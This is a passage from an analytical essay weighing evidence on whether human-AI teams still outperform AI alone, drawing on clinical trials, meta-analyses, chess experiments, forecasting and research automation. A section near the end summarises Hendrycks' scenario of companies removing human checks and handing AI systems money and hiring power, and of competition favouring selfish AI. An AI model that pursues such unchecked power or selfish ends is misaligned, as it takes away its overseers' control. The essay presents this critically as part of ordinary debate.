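| Overlap | AI advice harms the person when the AI's precision is below | AI alone beats the team when its precision is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | never | 5.74 |
| 0.45 | never | 1.55 |
| 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At an overlap above 0.75, the team is never the best choice. It is better for the person to work alone until the AI becomes more precise than she is, and for the AI to work alone after that. At an overlap of 0.1, the AI has to be nearly six times as precise as the person before including her makes the result worse.

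Suppose the overlap is 0.1 and the AI is three times as precise as the person. The AI alone has an expected squared error of 0.25, and the team has 0.224 even though she double-counts the overlap. An ideal user of the same advice would reach 0.222, so her mistake adds very little error. When the AI is six times as precise, its error is 0.143 alone and 0.144 with her, while an ideal partner would lower it to 0.139. She still knows something useful, but she weights it so badly that the AI does slightly better alone.

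Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. But the AI's precision cannot exceed that of all the cues it has access to, and if that limit is below the threshold, the team stays ahead. The threshold also depends on the mistake the person makes. Training, or an interface that separates new information from what the person already knows, would raise it. Other mistakes, such as overconfidence or a general distrust of machines, would lead to a different threshold, and the model does not cover them.

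### When the machine has every cue the person has

So far the person has always known something that the AI did not. Suppose instead that the AI has all of her cues and some others. The shared cues are then simply her cues, so *λ* = *h*/*a*, and the formula for what an ideal person learns from the AI becomes

(1 − *h*/*a*)² / (1/*a* − *h*/*a*²) = *a* − *h*.

Adding this to her own precision, *h*, gives *a*, the AI's precision, so even an ideal team gains nothing from the person. Amin and colleagues write that a person who uses the AI perfectly always adds value, but their proof assumes that she has at least one cue the AI lacks.

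With an AI of precision 4 and a person of precision 1, the overlap in this case is only 0.25. That counts as low, and yet she has nothing to offer. Overlap measures how much of the AI's information is old news to the person. For the replacement argument one has to ask the reverse, namely how much of the person's information the AI already has. That share is *λa*/*h*, and the condition for automation is simpler when written in terms of it. The AI alone beats a team that double-counts when it has more than

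1/2 + *h* / (2(*p* + *a*))

of the person's cues. In the worked case, this means 57 per cent at an overlap of 0.1 and 74 per cent at 0.67. As the AI becomes very precise, the second term shrinks towards zero and the limit approaches one half. A person who double-counts can therefore improve on an extremely strong AI only if about half of what she knows, or more, is unknown to it. An ideal person can improve on it with a single private cue.

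In this model, a partner that is weaker on average can still help. Whether people hold information that the machine lacks matters more than their average performance, so the second premise does not follow from the first.

A weaker partner may help very little in practice. If the AI has a precision of 100 and the person's cues are all private, even an ideal combination lowers the expected squared error by only about 1 per cent. This still counts as complementarity by the usual definition, but *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* objects that the definition ignores the size of the gain and the time, training and attention it requires.

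Having every cue is also harder for the AI than it sounds. In Go, Kellin Pelrine had the same view of the board as KataGo, but only he could see that a looped group was in danger. A cue in the model is better understood as something a partner has extracted from the data. The model also assumes that the AI combines its cues perfectly and errs only because evidence is missing or noisy. A real system can have the right information and misuse it, which gives people another way to help.

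The human contribution would be secure if the share of private cues stayed the same while AI improved. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap, at least, stays roughly constant across AI generations. In their model, the AI draws cues at random from a fixed pool, so it picks up cues the person knows and cues she doesn't in steady proportions. This holds only while the AI's sources stay the same. New sensors or kinds of data enlarge the pool, and people may also change what they pay attention to.

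Even with a fixed pool, a growing AI picks up more and more of the person's cues, and only those outside the pool stay private. For a doctor, these might include how a patient moves or what he says near the end of a consultation. If a hospital records consultations and gives the recordings to the AI, these cues enter the pool without the AI becoming any more capable. People can also acquire new private information, such as by asking the patient a new question. Whether they stay ahead this way depends a good deal on what institutions record and which systems can access it, and tests of AI capability do not measure either.

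### Who wins the disagreements

A person with private information can still lower the team's results if she relies on it at the wrong moments. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example of using it well, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. People also overrule formulas when they wrongly think they have found an exception like this.

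*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* turns this into exact conditions for questions with two possible answers. Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the team gives the answer they share. Only disagreements can then make a difference, and the team beats both of its members if and only if two things are true:

- *Human correction*: when the team sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
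- *Algorithmic correction*: when the team sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong.

When the AI is more accurate than the person, whether the team outperforms the AI depends only on the person's corrections. Each time she rightly overrules the AI, the team gains one correct answer over the AI working alone, and each time she wrongly overrules it, the team loses one. The proof only counts these cases, so the theorem needs no assumptions about cues or precision. It shows which cases to count but cannot be used to explain why a team succeeds.

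The paper applies the conditions to seven clinical studies. In all of them, clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. The last two columns of the table show how often clinicians rightly and wrongly kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Rightly overruled the AI | Wrongly overruled the AI |
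|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Knee lesions (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |

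In the first three studies, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, though only slightly for the X-rays, and the team was more accurate than either. In the other four, the AI was the more accurate partner, and the team's accuracy fell between the two.

The X-ray study also departs from the simple theorem, because the team sometimes dropped an answer that both members had given. Clinicians abandoned a correct shared answer 16 times and a wrong one ten times, a net loss of six. A more general version of the theorem allows for this, provided that right corrections outnumber wrong ones by more than the net loss in both directions. Here the margins were 36 and 33.

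The paper calls the pattern in the last four studies a "dominance trap". It argues that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, so the team loses the benefit of their judgement. The counts fit this explanation poorly, because the clinicians deferred to the AI too little. Across the four studies, clinicians who were right while the AI was wrong gave up their answer in only 169 of 1,188 cases (14 per cent). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer in 1,339 of 2,016 cases (66 per cent).

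In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians held on to wrong answers just as often, in 66 per cent of such cases, yet the team still came out ahead. The clinicians were the better partner, so when they and the AI disagreed, they were right more often than it was. The trap may therefore arise without any change in people's behaviour, because the same habits do more harm when the AI is the stronger partner.

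The paper suggests measures to keep people thinking for themselves, such as asking for their judgement before they see the AI's. All seven studies already did that, and it may have made clinicians more attached to their first answer. The studies differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so they can't show what caused the failures, but they give little reason to think that more independence would have helped.

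### Partners who make the same mistakes

Two partners who are wrong about the same cases can correct few of each other's errors. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) consider any rule that uses a person's and an AI's answers, and how confident each is, to produce a team answer. They claim that no such rule can beat the better partner if the correlation between the partners' errors is above a critical value. For equally accurate partners who do little better than chance, that value is roughly their accuracy. The claim does not cover discussions in which the partners arrive at a new answer.

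The critical values are unreliable outside that narrow range. For two partners with the same accuracy *c*, the paper's formula gives *c*²/(1 − *c*). At 75 per cent accuracy this is 2.25, which no correlation can reach, so the formula does not rule out a gain for any such pair. Yet in the paper's example, two radiologists who are each 75 per cent accurate, with an error correlation of 0.80, supposedly cannot gain from each other. The example uses an approximation meant for partners near chance, which does not apply at 75 per cent accuracy.

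The claim for equal partners has a more basic problem. If the random errors in their evidence follow a joint normal distribution, which is the natural way to complete the paper's model, averaging the evidence cancels some of the error at any correlation below 1. The confidence scores contain enough information to do this, so two equally good partners could always gain at least a little. The claim that combining judgments cannot help is firmer for unequal partners when the AI has every cue the person has.

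The data in the paper support a weaker conclusion, that teams gain more when their members make different mistakes, even if there is no sharp line past which they gain nothing. Guo and colleagues paired 145 people with 20 image-recognition models, which gave 4,000 pairs for analysis. Combining answers raised accuracy by 4.2 per cent on average when the error correlation was below their threshold. Above it, the average gain was 0.3 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

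### A weaker partner in simulated chess

A partner that makes different mistakes helps a team only if something can tell which partner to follow. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) studied this choice using teams of two chess networks, with no human players. Maia learned only from human games and plays like a strong amateur rated about 1900, while Leela learned only by playing against itself. If the two networks disagreed on a move, a third program, the "manager", chose between their moves; otherwise the team played the move they agreed on. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, and a draw counted as half a win.

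The first team's two members were almost equally strong, with Maia scoring 40 per cent alone and Leela 35 per cent. Choosing between them at random gave a score in between. With a stronger version of Stockfish as manager, the team scored 48 per cent, rising to about 50 per cent when the manager searched more deeply. At its deepest setting, that manager would have scored 94 per cent playing alone.

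A manager that knew no chess at the start did better, and its team scored 54 per cent. It learned from the results of games in which either Maia's or Leela's move was chosen when the two disagreed, and it saw only the position, not the two suggested moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that Stockfish was too strong for the job. It evaluates a move as if a player of its own strength will make the moves that follow, but Maia or Leela had to make them. Knowing the partners' weaknesses was more useful for choosing between them than being excellent at chess. The two amateurs who won the first Freestyle tournament had also studied where their engines went wrong.

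Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia unchanged and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. Both kinds of manager still improved on Leela alone in the least unequal team, but neither did in the other two. Only an "oracle" continued to benefit considerably from Maia in those teams. This program had access to the opponent's decision rule, so it could play out the rest of the game after each suggested move and compare the results.

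Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude from this that a much weaker partner still has a lot to contribute. The evidence for that is thin. No real team has an oracle, and an oracle would benefit from a second suggestion from almost any source, because it can check which of the two works. Showing that Maia's human-like judgement made the difference would require giving the oracle moves from another program of the same strength, and the paper reports no such test.

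The experiment is more informative about why ordinary managers fail. In the unequal teams, the oracle rarely chose Maia's move, so a few decisions probably accounted for most of the gain. A manager has to find these among many others where following Maia would be a mistake. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for simple signs in the managed team of near-equals, such as the number of pieces left or the freedom of the king, but none separated the positions well. A manager that used only a simple weighted sum of these signs chose the same partner every time.

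This matters as much to the second premise as private information does, because a person may still be right occasionally long after it stops being possible to tell when.

### The assumption of a correct answer

All of this work assumes that there is a correct answer. That answer is a number for Amin and colleagues, a diagnosis in the clinical studies, a label for each picture for Guo and colleagues, and the result of the game for the chess teams. Someone who knows the answer can score the person, the machine and the team on one scale. If the machine makes no mistakes on that scale, no team can beat it, whatever the person knows.

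The correct answer usually becomes known only after the decision, if at all. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out, complementarity therefore describes a team's record on past cases, and a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust herself or the machine about her current patient. For some decisions, such as whether a few more months of life are worth a painful treatment, the only correct answer is what the patient wants, and nobody can apply a formula for the team's error until someone has decided what counts as an error.

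## Human-AI teams outside games

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people work with an AI system on tasks such as spotting fake reviews, reading scans or writing. Most compare people who have AI help with people who don't, so they test only augmentation. Fewer also score the AI alone. Only these can test the first two premises of the replacement argument, that machines already do a task at least as well as people and that the human part then adds nothing.

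### The experiments of 2020 to 2023

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the team. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 results. The meta-analysis compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. On average, teams did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

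That average combines two opposite results. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was the stronger partner (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

One group of researchers produced both results with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each task. In classifying bird pictures, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The clinical studies in the previous section suggest a simpler explanation, that the same habits do more harm when the AI is better than the person.

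The kind of task mattered too. Working together lowered performance when teams chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and raised it when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). But only 34 results concerned creation, and a gain of that size could be chance. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

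These results are dated, since most of the systems were built for a single task and came before the current generation of language models. The analysis also excluded tasks that only a person and an AI together could do, the case that interested Licklider most, because it required a score for each working alone.

### Feedback and learning

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis that first appeared in December 2025, recorded what participants in all 74 papers could learn from. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, offered no practice and never revealed the right answers.

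Ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. Teams with feedback did slightly better than the better partner working alone (*g* = 0.12), and teams without it did worse (*g* = −0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether the AI's advice was correct.

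The favourable figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so some other difference between the studies could be responsible. Berger and colleagues checked, one at a time, the factors recorded in the original meta-analysis, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

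Even effective feedback may not make a human-AI team better than the AI alone. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. But someone who learns only to defer can at best match the AI, like a centaur who copies the engine's moves. Many jobs also provide little feedback, or provide it months later.

### The same comparison with generative AI

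*AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 successor by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). It draws 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results, from 54 experiments, include a score for the AI alone. Most researchers still do not make this comparison, which would show whether the human partner is needed.

In experiments that compared teams with the better partner, teams again did worse (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20, and the interval around that estimate overlaps with the one from 2024, so there is no good evidence that the gap has widened. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is weak evidence at most, because Vaccaro and colleagues examined many factors without correcting for the number of comparisons.

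AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The agents accepted only peer-reviewed work, which excludes most experiments with the latest models.

### Medicine

Medical researchers have run the most direct recent tests of human-AI teams. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the unaided group.

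One explanation was that the physicians did not know how to use the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 for collaboration. It made its own diagnosis, pointed out where this agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticised both. Of the seventy American physicians who took part, some saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, but neither did better than the AI.

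*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, and difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses per case. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw the model's suggestion and could revise their answers.

| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
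|---|---|---|---|
| General diagnosis, GPT-4 (Goh) | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| General diagnosis, collaborative GPT-4 (Everett) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 (Bentegeac) | 37% | 58% | 77% |

*From Tool to Teammate* gives the figure as 87 per cent in its results section and 90 per cent in its abstract. The difference from the teams was not statistically significant with either figure. But the score for the AI alone is based on only 30 graded answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

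In the kidney trial, the team lost points when clinicians did not accept GPT-5's corrections. In 178 answers the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Clinicians accepted the correction in 85 of these and kept a wrong answer in the other 93. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one was spoiled by a wrong suggestion from the AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), which studied a different system, individual physicians corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their wrong diagnoses after AI advice.

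All three trials in the table used prepared case descriptions, which favours the AI. The model received the same history and test results as the clinician, so she had no information about the patient that the model lacked. Someone had also already chosen which facts to include. Bentegeac and colleagues caution that real clinical data are fragmented and noisy, and they decline to infer from their result that AI could replace clinicians in practice.

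The evidence from medical imaging is more mixed. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78 per cent of them at telling diseased from healthy patients, but using it did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI instead read the cases it was confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they were unsure.

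Another way around the problem is to let a formula combine the two opinions. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, senior doctors gave a confidence score for each of 100 cases, and the final score was the average of theirs and the AI's. The combination was right 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 96.8 per cent for the doctors alone and 97 per cent for the AI alone. Its lead over the AI is only about one case in 100, and the two figures may not cover the same images. Still, the result fits a broader finding, mentioned by Berger and colleagues, that complementarity is well documented when a statistical rule combines independent human and AI judgements. People tend to lose the benefit when they have to combine the judgements themselves.

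Reviews of the medical literature are consistent with these trials but add little certainty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies up to June 2025 and concluded that teams did not always beat the AI alone. Only two of the ten could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy, and the resulting interval ranged from a large loss to a thirtyfold gain. A larger analysis of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they had to commit to an answer first. This is further reason to doubt that making people think independently will fix their use of AI.

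### Forecasting

Forecasting avoids one weakness of the medical trials because the answers are not yet known. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study of 78 adults recruited in Berkeley, California, who worked in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 had access to one of four language models. They forecast events on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, and each participant entered their own probability.

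The score is 100 times the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering "50 per cent" would score 25. Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had worked.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
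| Person who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Person who used the AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Person who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's own odds | | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, slightly lower than that of people without it and far higher than that of the models. Those who used the AI to check a guess would have done better by answering "50 per cent" every time.

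Nine people did better than both the average model and the best two models, which scored 4.6. Their results are the most encouraging for human-AI teams in any of the recent trials, but the evidence is thin. Their lead over the models as a group was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). Ming identified the groups only afterwards, so the study can't show whether their way of working made them accurate. The group sizes would also fit eight, three and three whole teams, in which case the nine individual successes may be three team successes. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger study.

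Her participants were not trained forecasters, and it is less clear how AI compares with people who are. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reported a large lead for experts over OpenAI's model o3, based on the experts' median Brier score of 0.0225 over 157 questions and a score of 0.1352 for o3, both on the unmultiplied scale. The experts' mean was 0.1573, so if o3's score is a mean, as Brier scores usually are, the experts had no lead. A few months later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described an AI system that was statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, on a standard set of questions that the system's developers call relatively easy.

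A weaker forecaster can still help a stronger one by making different mistakes, but that forecaster could be another program rather than a person. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that AI models improve their forecasts by discussing them with different models, but not with copies of themselves.

### Mathematics

Nobody seems to have run a trial in mathematics that compares a mathematician, an AI and the two together on the same problems. *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2026) explains part of the difficulty: interactive collaboration is probably the more realistic way to use a language model, but it is hard to test experimentally. The paper instead tested a model alone, by asking it to improve on the results of a 2020 article. For one kind of bound, all three attempts matched an improvement that researchers had published in 2025. For the other kind,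 the model got no further than the trivial result in the original article.

The rest of the evidence consists of reports from people who worked with AI, which cannot show what either side would have done alone. In these reports, the human share of the work has shrunk quickly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery*, broke a hard problem into smaller ones for their system, chose suitable methods and checked the intermediate steps, and arrived at a complete proof this way. *The AI Research Assistant* (February 2026) still held that AI could not do mathematics reliably and that people must supply the intuition and the strategy. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (July 2026) described a case in which the AI did much more of the discovery and mathematicians then checked, digested and presented the result.

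Scores on set problems have risen even faster. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reported a record 48 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems with checkable answers. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026), and the benchmark's makers declared the tier saturated.

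Such a benchmark leaves out the work a mathematician does in posing the problem and judging whether an answer is interesting. *The Mathematician Leads* (2026) argues that mathematicians should stay responsible for the agenda, the standards of evidence and the final claims. This is mostly a view about who should be accountable for the work. It could be right even if an AI would choose better problems, so it is not evidence against the first premise.

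### Software and AI research

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that software was already in its centaur phase. He said the phase could be very brief, though demand for software engineers might rise while it lasted. Infobae, which reported the interview, describes the expected sequence: AI does part of the work under supervision, then all of it under supervision, and finally all of it without supervision. It says the same cycle took 15 to 20 years in chess, which is at the upper end of what the tournament record supports.

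Amodei runs a company that sells AI for programming, so he has unusual access to the evidence and an interest in how people read it. The same is true of AI companies when they publish figures about their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate.

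OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The measurements are again the company's own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

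Anthropic's figure shows who is in charge of a piece of work, but not how much worse the result would be without a supervisor. OpenAI's figure comes closer to testing the second premise, since an agent that needed help to succeed would presumably have done worse without it. This suggests that the team still beats the AI alone on tasks of this length. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had also run the same tasks with no help allowed, and if it were clear how much thinking an intervention involved.

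In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues, working outside the AI companies, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions ended similarly.

The study covers only two cases, and researchers may judge work on their own question by how closely it resembles theirs. It still separates two abilities that the companies' totals combine. The agents could carry out the experiments but fell short of producing research that an expert in the question would accept. If that holds more widely, people's remaining contribution in this field is to judge what to try and what a result shows, which is close to the role Licklider gave them in 1960.

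### How many tasks resemble chess?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general reason to doubt the first premise. They argue that few real cognitive tasks resemble chess, where human limitations are so severe that machines could far outperform people. In many other tasks, they think, people already perform close to the best possible level, because the remaining errors come from unpredictable chance events. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

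Their prediction has held up reasonably well. The best AI forecasters had matched superforecasters by late 2025, as one would expect if both were near a ceiling. In Ming's pilot, none of the four models beat the market.

Evidence from medicine also gives some support to the view that the arrangement will last. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, in which the models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The review inevitably covers older models. In the kidney trial, however, GPT-5 scored twice as high as specialists without AI. The specialists evidently had much room to improve, though they also had no reference works to consult.

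But the first premise of the replacement argument requires only that machines do at least as well as people, not that they far surpass them. If people are already close to the limit in some task, an AI can satisfy the premise by catching up, and a human partner then has little error left to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore a better argument against AI forecasters becoming superhuman than against AI replacing human forecasters.

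A task in which people stay ahead of AI would count against the premise. Research is one candidate, given the rejected papers, and clinical work outside prepared cases may be another. So far, AI has made more progress in both than researchers have made in measuring performance, since nobody has a good way to score an open-ended project or a whole consultation.

### Where teams still lead

Human-AI teams still have their clearest lead in long, loosely defined work, such as research projects and large pieces of software, where AI agents make mistakes that people notice and correct. The evidence is a company's count of interventions and two case studies, and the models are changing every few months. Teams probably also lead in tasks where the person knows things that nobody has written down for the AI, but the recent trials gave both partners the same material, so they could not detect this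 advantage. Teams looked promising in creative work in 2024, but there were too few results to be sure.

In diagnosis from written cases, human-AI teams no longer outperform AI alone. Adding a physician has brought no measurable gain and has sometimes made the results much worse. Ordinary people who forecast with an AI also do worse on average than the AI alone, except for a handful who may have found a better way to use it. In mathematics, a human partner can add very little when the problem is already set and its answer can be checked.

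Combining independent readings by formula may keep people useful for longer, even where the AI is slightly better. In the ultrasound study, doctors improved the result by supplying a number, which a formula combined with the AI's. They did not discuss the case with the AI or decide when to overrule it. This counts as complementarity, but it is hardly the shared thinking Licklider had in mind, and a second AI with different weaknesses could supply the number too.

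## Whether being surpassed ends the partnership

The third premise of the replacement argument is that those who run the partnership will drop a partner who adds nothing, or lose out to competitors who have already done so. Being surpassed does not by itself lead to either outcome. In some medical trials, AI alone did better than physicians using it, but hospitals still employ physicians.

### What a slower partner costs

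The experiments on human-AI teams compared results and left out the drawbacks of including a person. One drawback is the time the person takes, which matters more as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the AI's part and one for the person's. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes and the whole job takes 65, with the person's part making up 92 per cent of that time. An AI that could also do the person's part 100 times faster would finish the job in six minutes. Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law, under which the part that hasn't been sped up limits the speed of the whole.

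The difference in speed could become much larger. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) notes that microprocessors operate a million to a billion times faster than neurons. At the lower figure, an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days for every second a person spends thinking. This comparison overstates the difference, because a brain runs billions of neurons in parallel and a language model needs an enormous number of operations for each word. Still, a person who has to approve every step a fast system takes will slow it down.

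The other cost is money. A test proposed in a discussion of the human, cyborg and AI periods accounts for it through the question of how best to divide a fixed budget, say $1,000 for a project, between people and AI. In the human period, all of the money should go to people. In the cyborg period, the best division gives some to both, even if the price of either changes tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, because moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse.

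A person can improve the AI's results and still fail this test. Suppose $100 buys either an hour of a doctor's time, which adds 1 to the precision of an estimate, or computing that adds 5. Suppose also that their evidence never overlaps, so the precisions add. Spending $1,000 on AI gives a precision of 50, and moving $100 of that to the doctor lowers it to 46, even though everything she knows is new to the AI. But if the AI runs out of useful data and its precision can't rise above 40, which costs $800, the remaining $200 is best spent on her. Private information therefore protects a person's role only where money can't buy the AI a substitute for it.

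Company accounts could supply figures for this test, such as a trading firm's spending on analysts and on AI tools. Somebody would have to decide which tasks count as part of the work, since even a sculptor may use AI for her correspondence. It is also unclear how to count people who only tell the AI what they want, because what they say may stay valuable after the AI has surpassed them at everything else.

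However, employers rarely start with an unspent budget. Consulting an employee who is already on salary costs little extra, so she may keep her job for years after a new firm would have stopped hiring people like her.

### Whether competition removes people

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, describes how companies might gradually remove people from the work. At first, a company has people check the AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, it drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist these changes lose out to those that adopt them.

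He presents this as a speculative story. His evidence is that AI developers have moved from rules that people could inspect to systems that learn by themselves and are harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up control when doing so improves performance. It is much weaker evidence that a company that keeps its people will fail, since he doesn't compare companies that kept their people with companies that didn't.

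Competition could also remove people who are still useful. Suppose a supervisor costs $100,000 a year and prevents a $5 million loss that would otherwise happen once every 20 years on average. She saves an average of $250,000 a year, so it makes sense to keep her. But a company that dismisses her has about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without such a loss, and would then be $1 million ahead of a rival that kept its supervisor. Anyone comparing the two companies would probably conclude that supervisors are a waste of money. What the third premise describes can therefore happen before the second premise is true.

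Hendrycks also argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems, and this claim has drawn the most direct reply. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it is less likely to produce selfish creatures when someone directs it. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding, in which people selected for friendliness and obedience. He thinks selfish AI is unlikely even in a highly competitive race. In his later Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he accepts that natural selection works on software as well as on living things, so he disagrees with Hendrycks only about what kind of selection AI systems undergo.

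If Boudry and Friederich are right, people have less reason to fear that AI will turn on them, but their place in the partnership is no safer. A company would find it easier to replace an employee with a helpful, obedient system than with a selfish one.

Competition has this effect only if rivals are free to do without people and customers care only about the result. But a law can require a doctor's signature, and churchgoers may want a human priest. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call jobs that a society reserves for people, such as priest and judge, "nostalgic jobs". In their economic model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But they also find that slowing automation to protect wages means giving up a growing share of output, and rival countries may not make the same choice.

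Reserving a job for people doesn't preserve human-AI symbiosis. A judge who may not leave any of her reasoning to a machine, for example, is working alone.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists would say that people need not be out of work just because AI is better than they are at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in the early 19th century to explain trade between countries. Two producers can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the gains depend on how much of one thing each gives up to make another.

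Suppose an AI system and a person can both write mathematical proofs and plan meals.

| | Proofs per hour | Meal plans per hour | Proofs given up for each meal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

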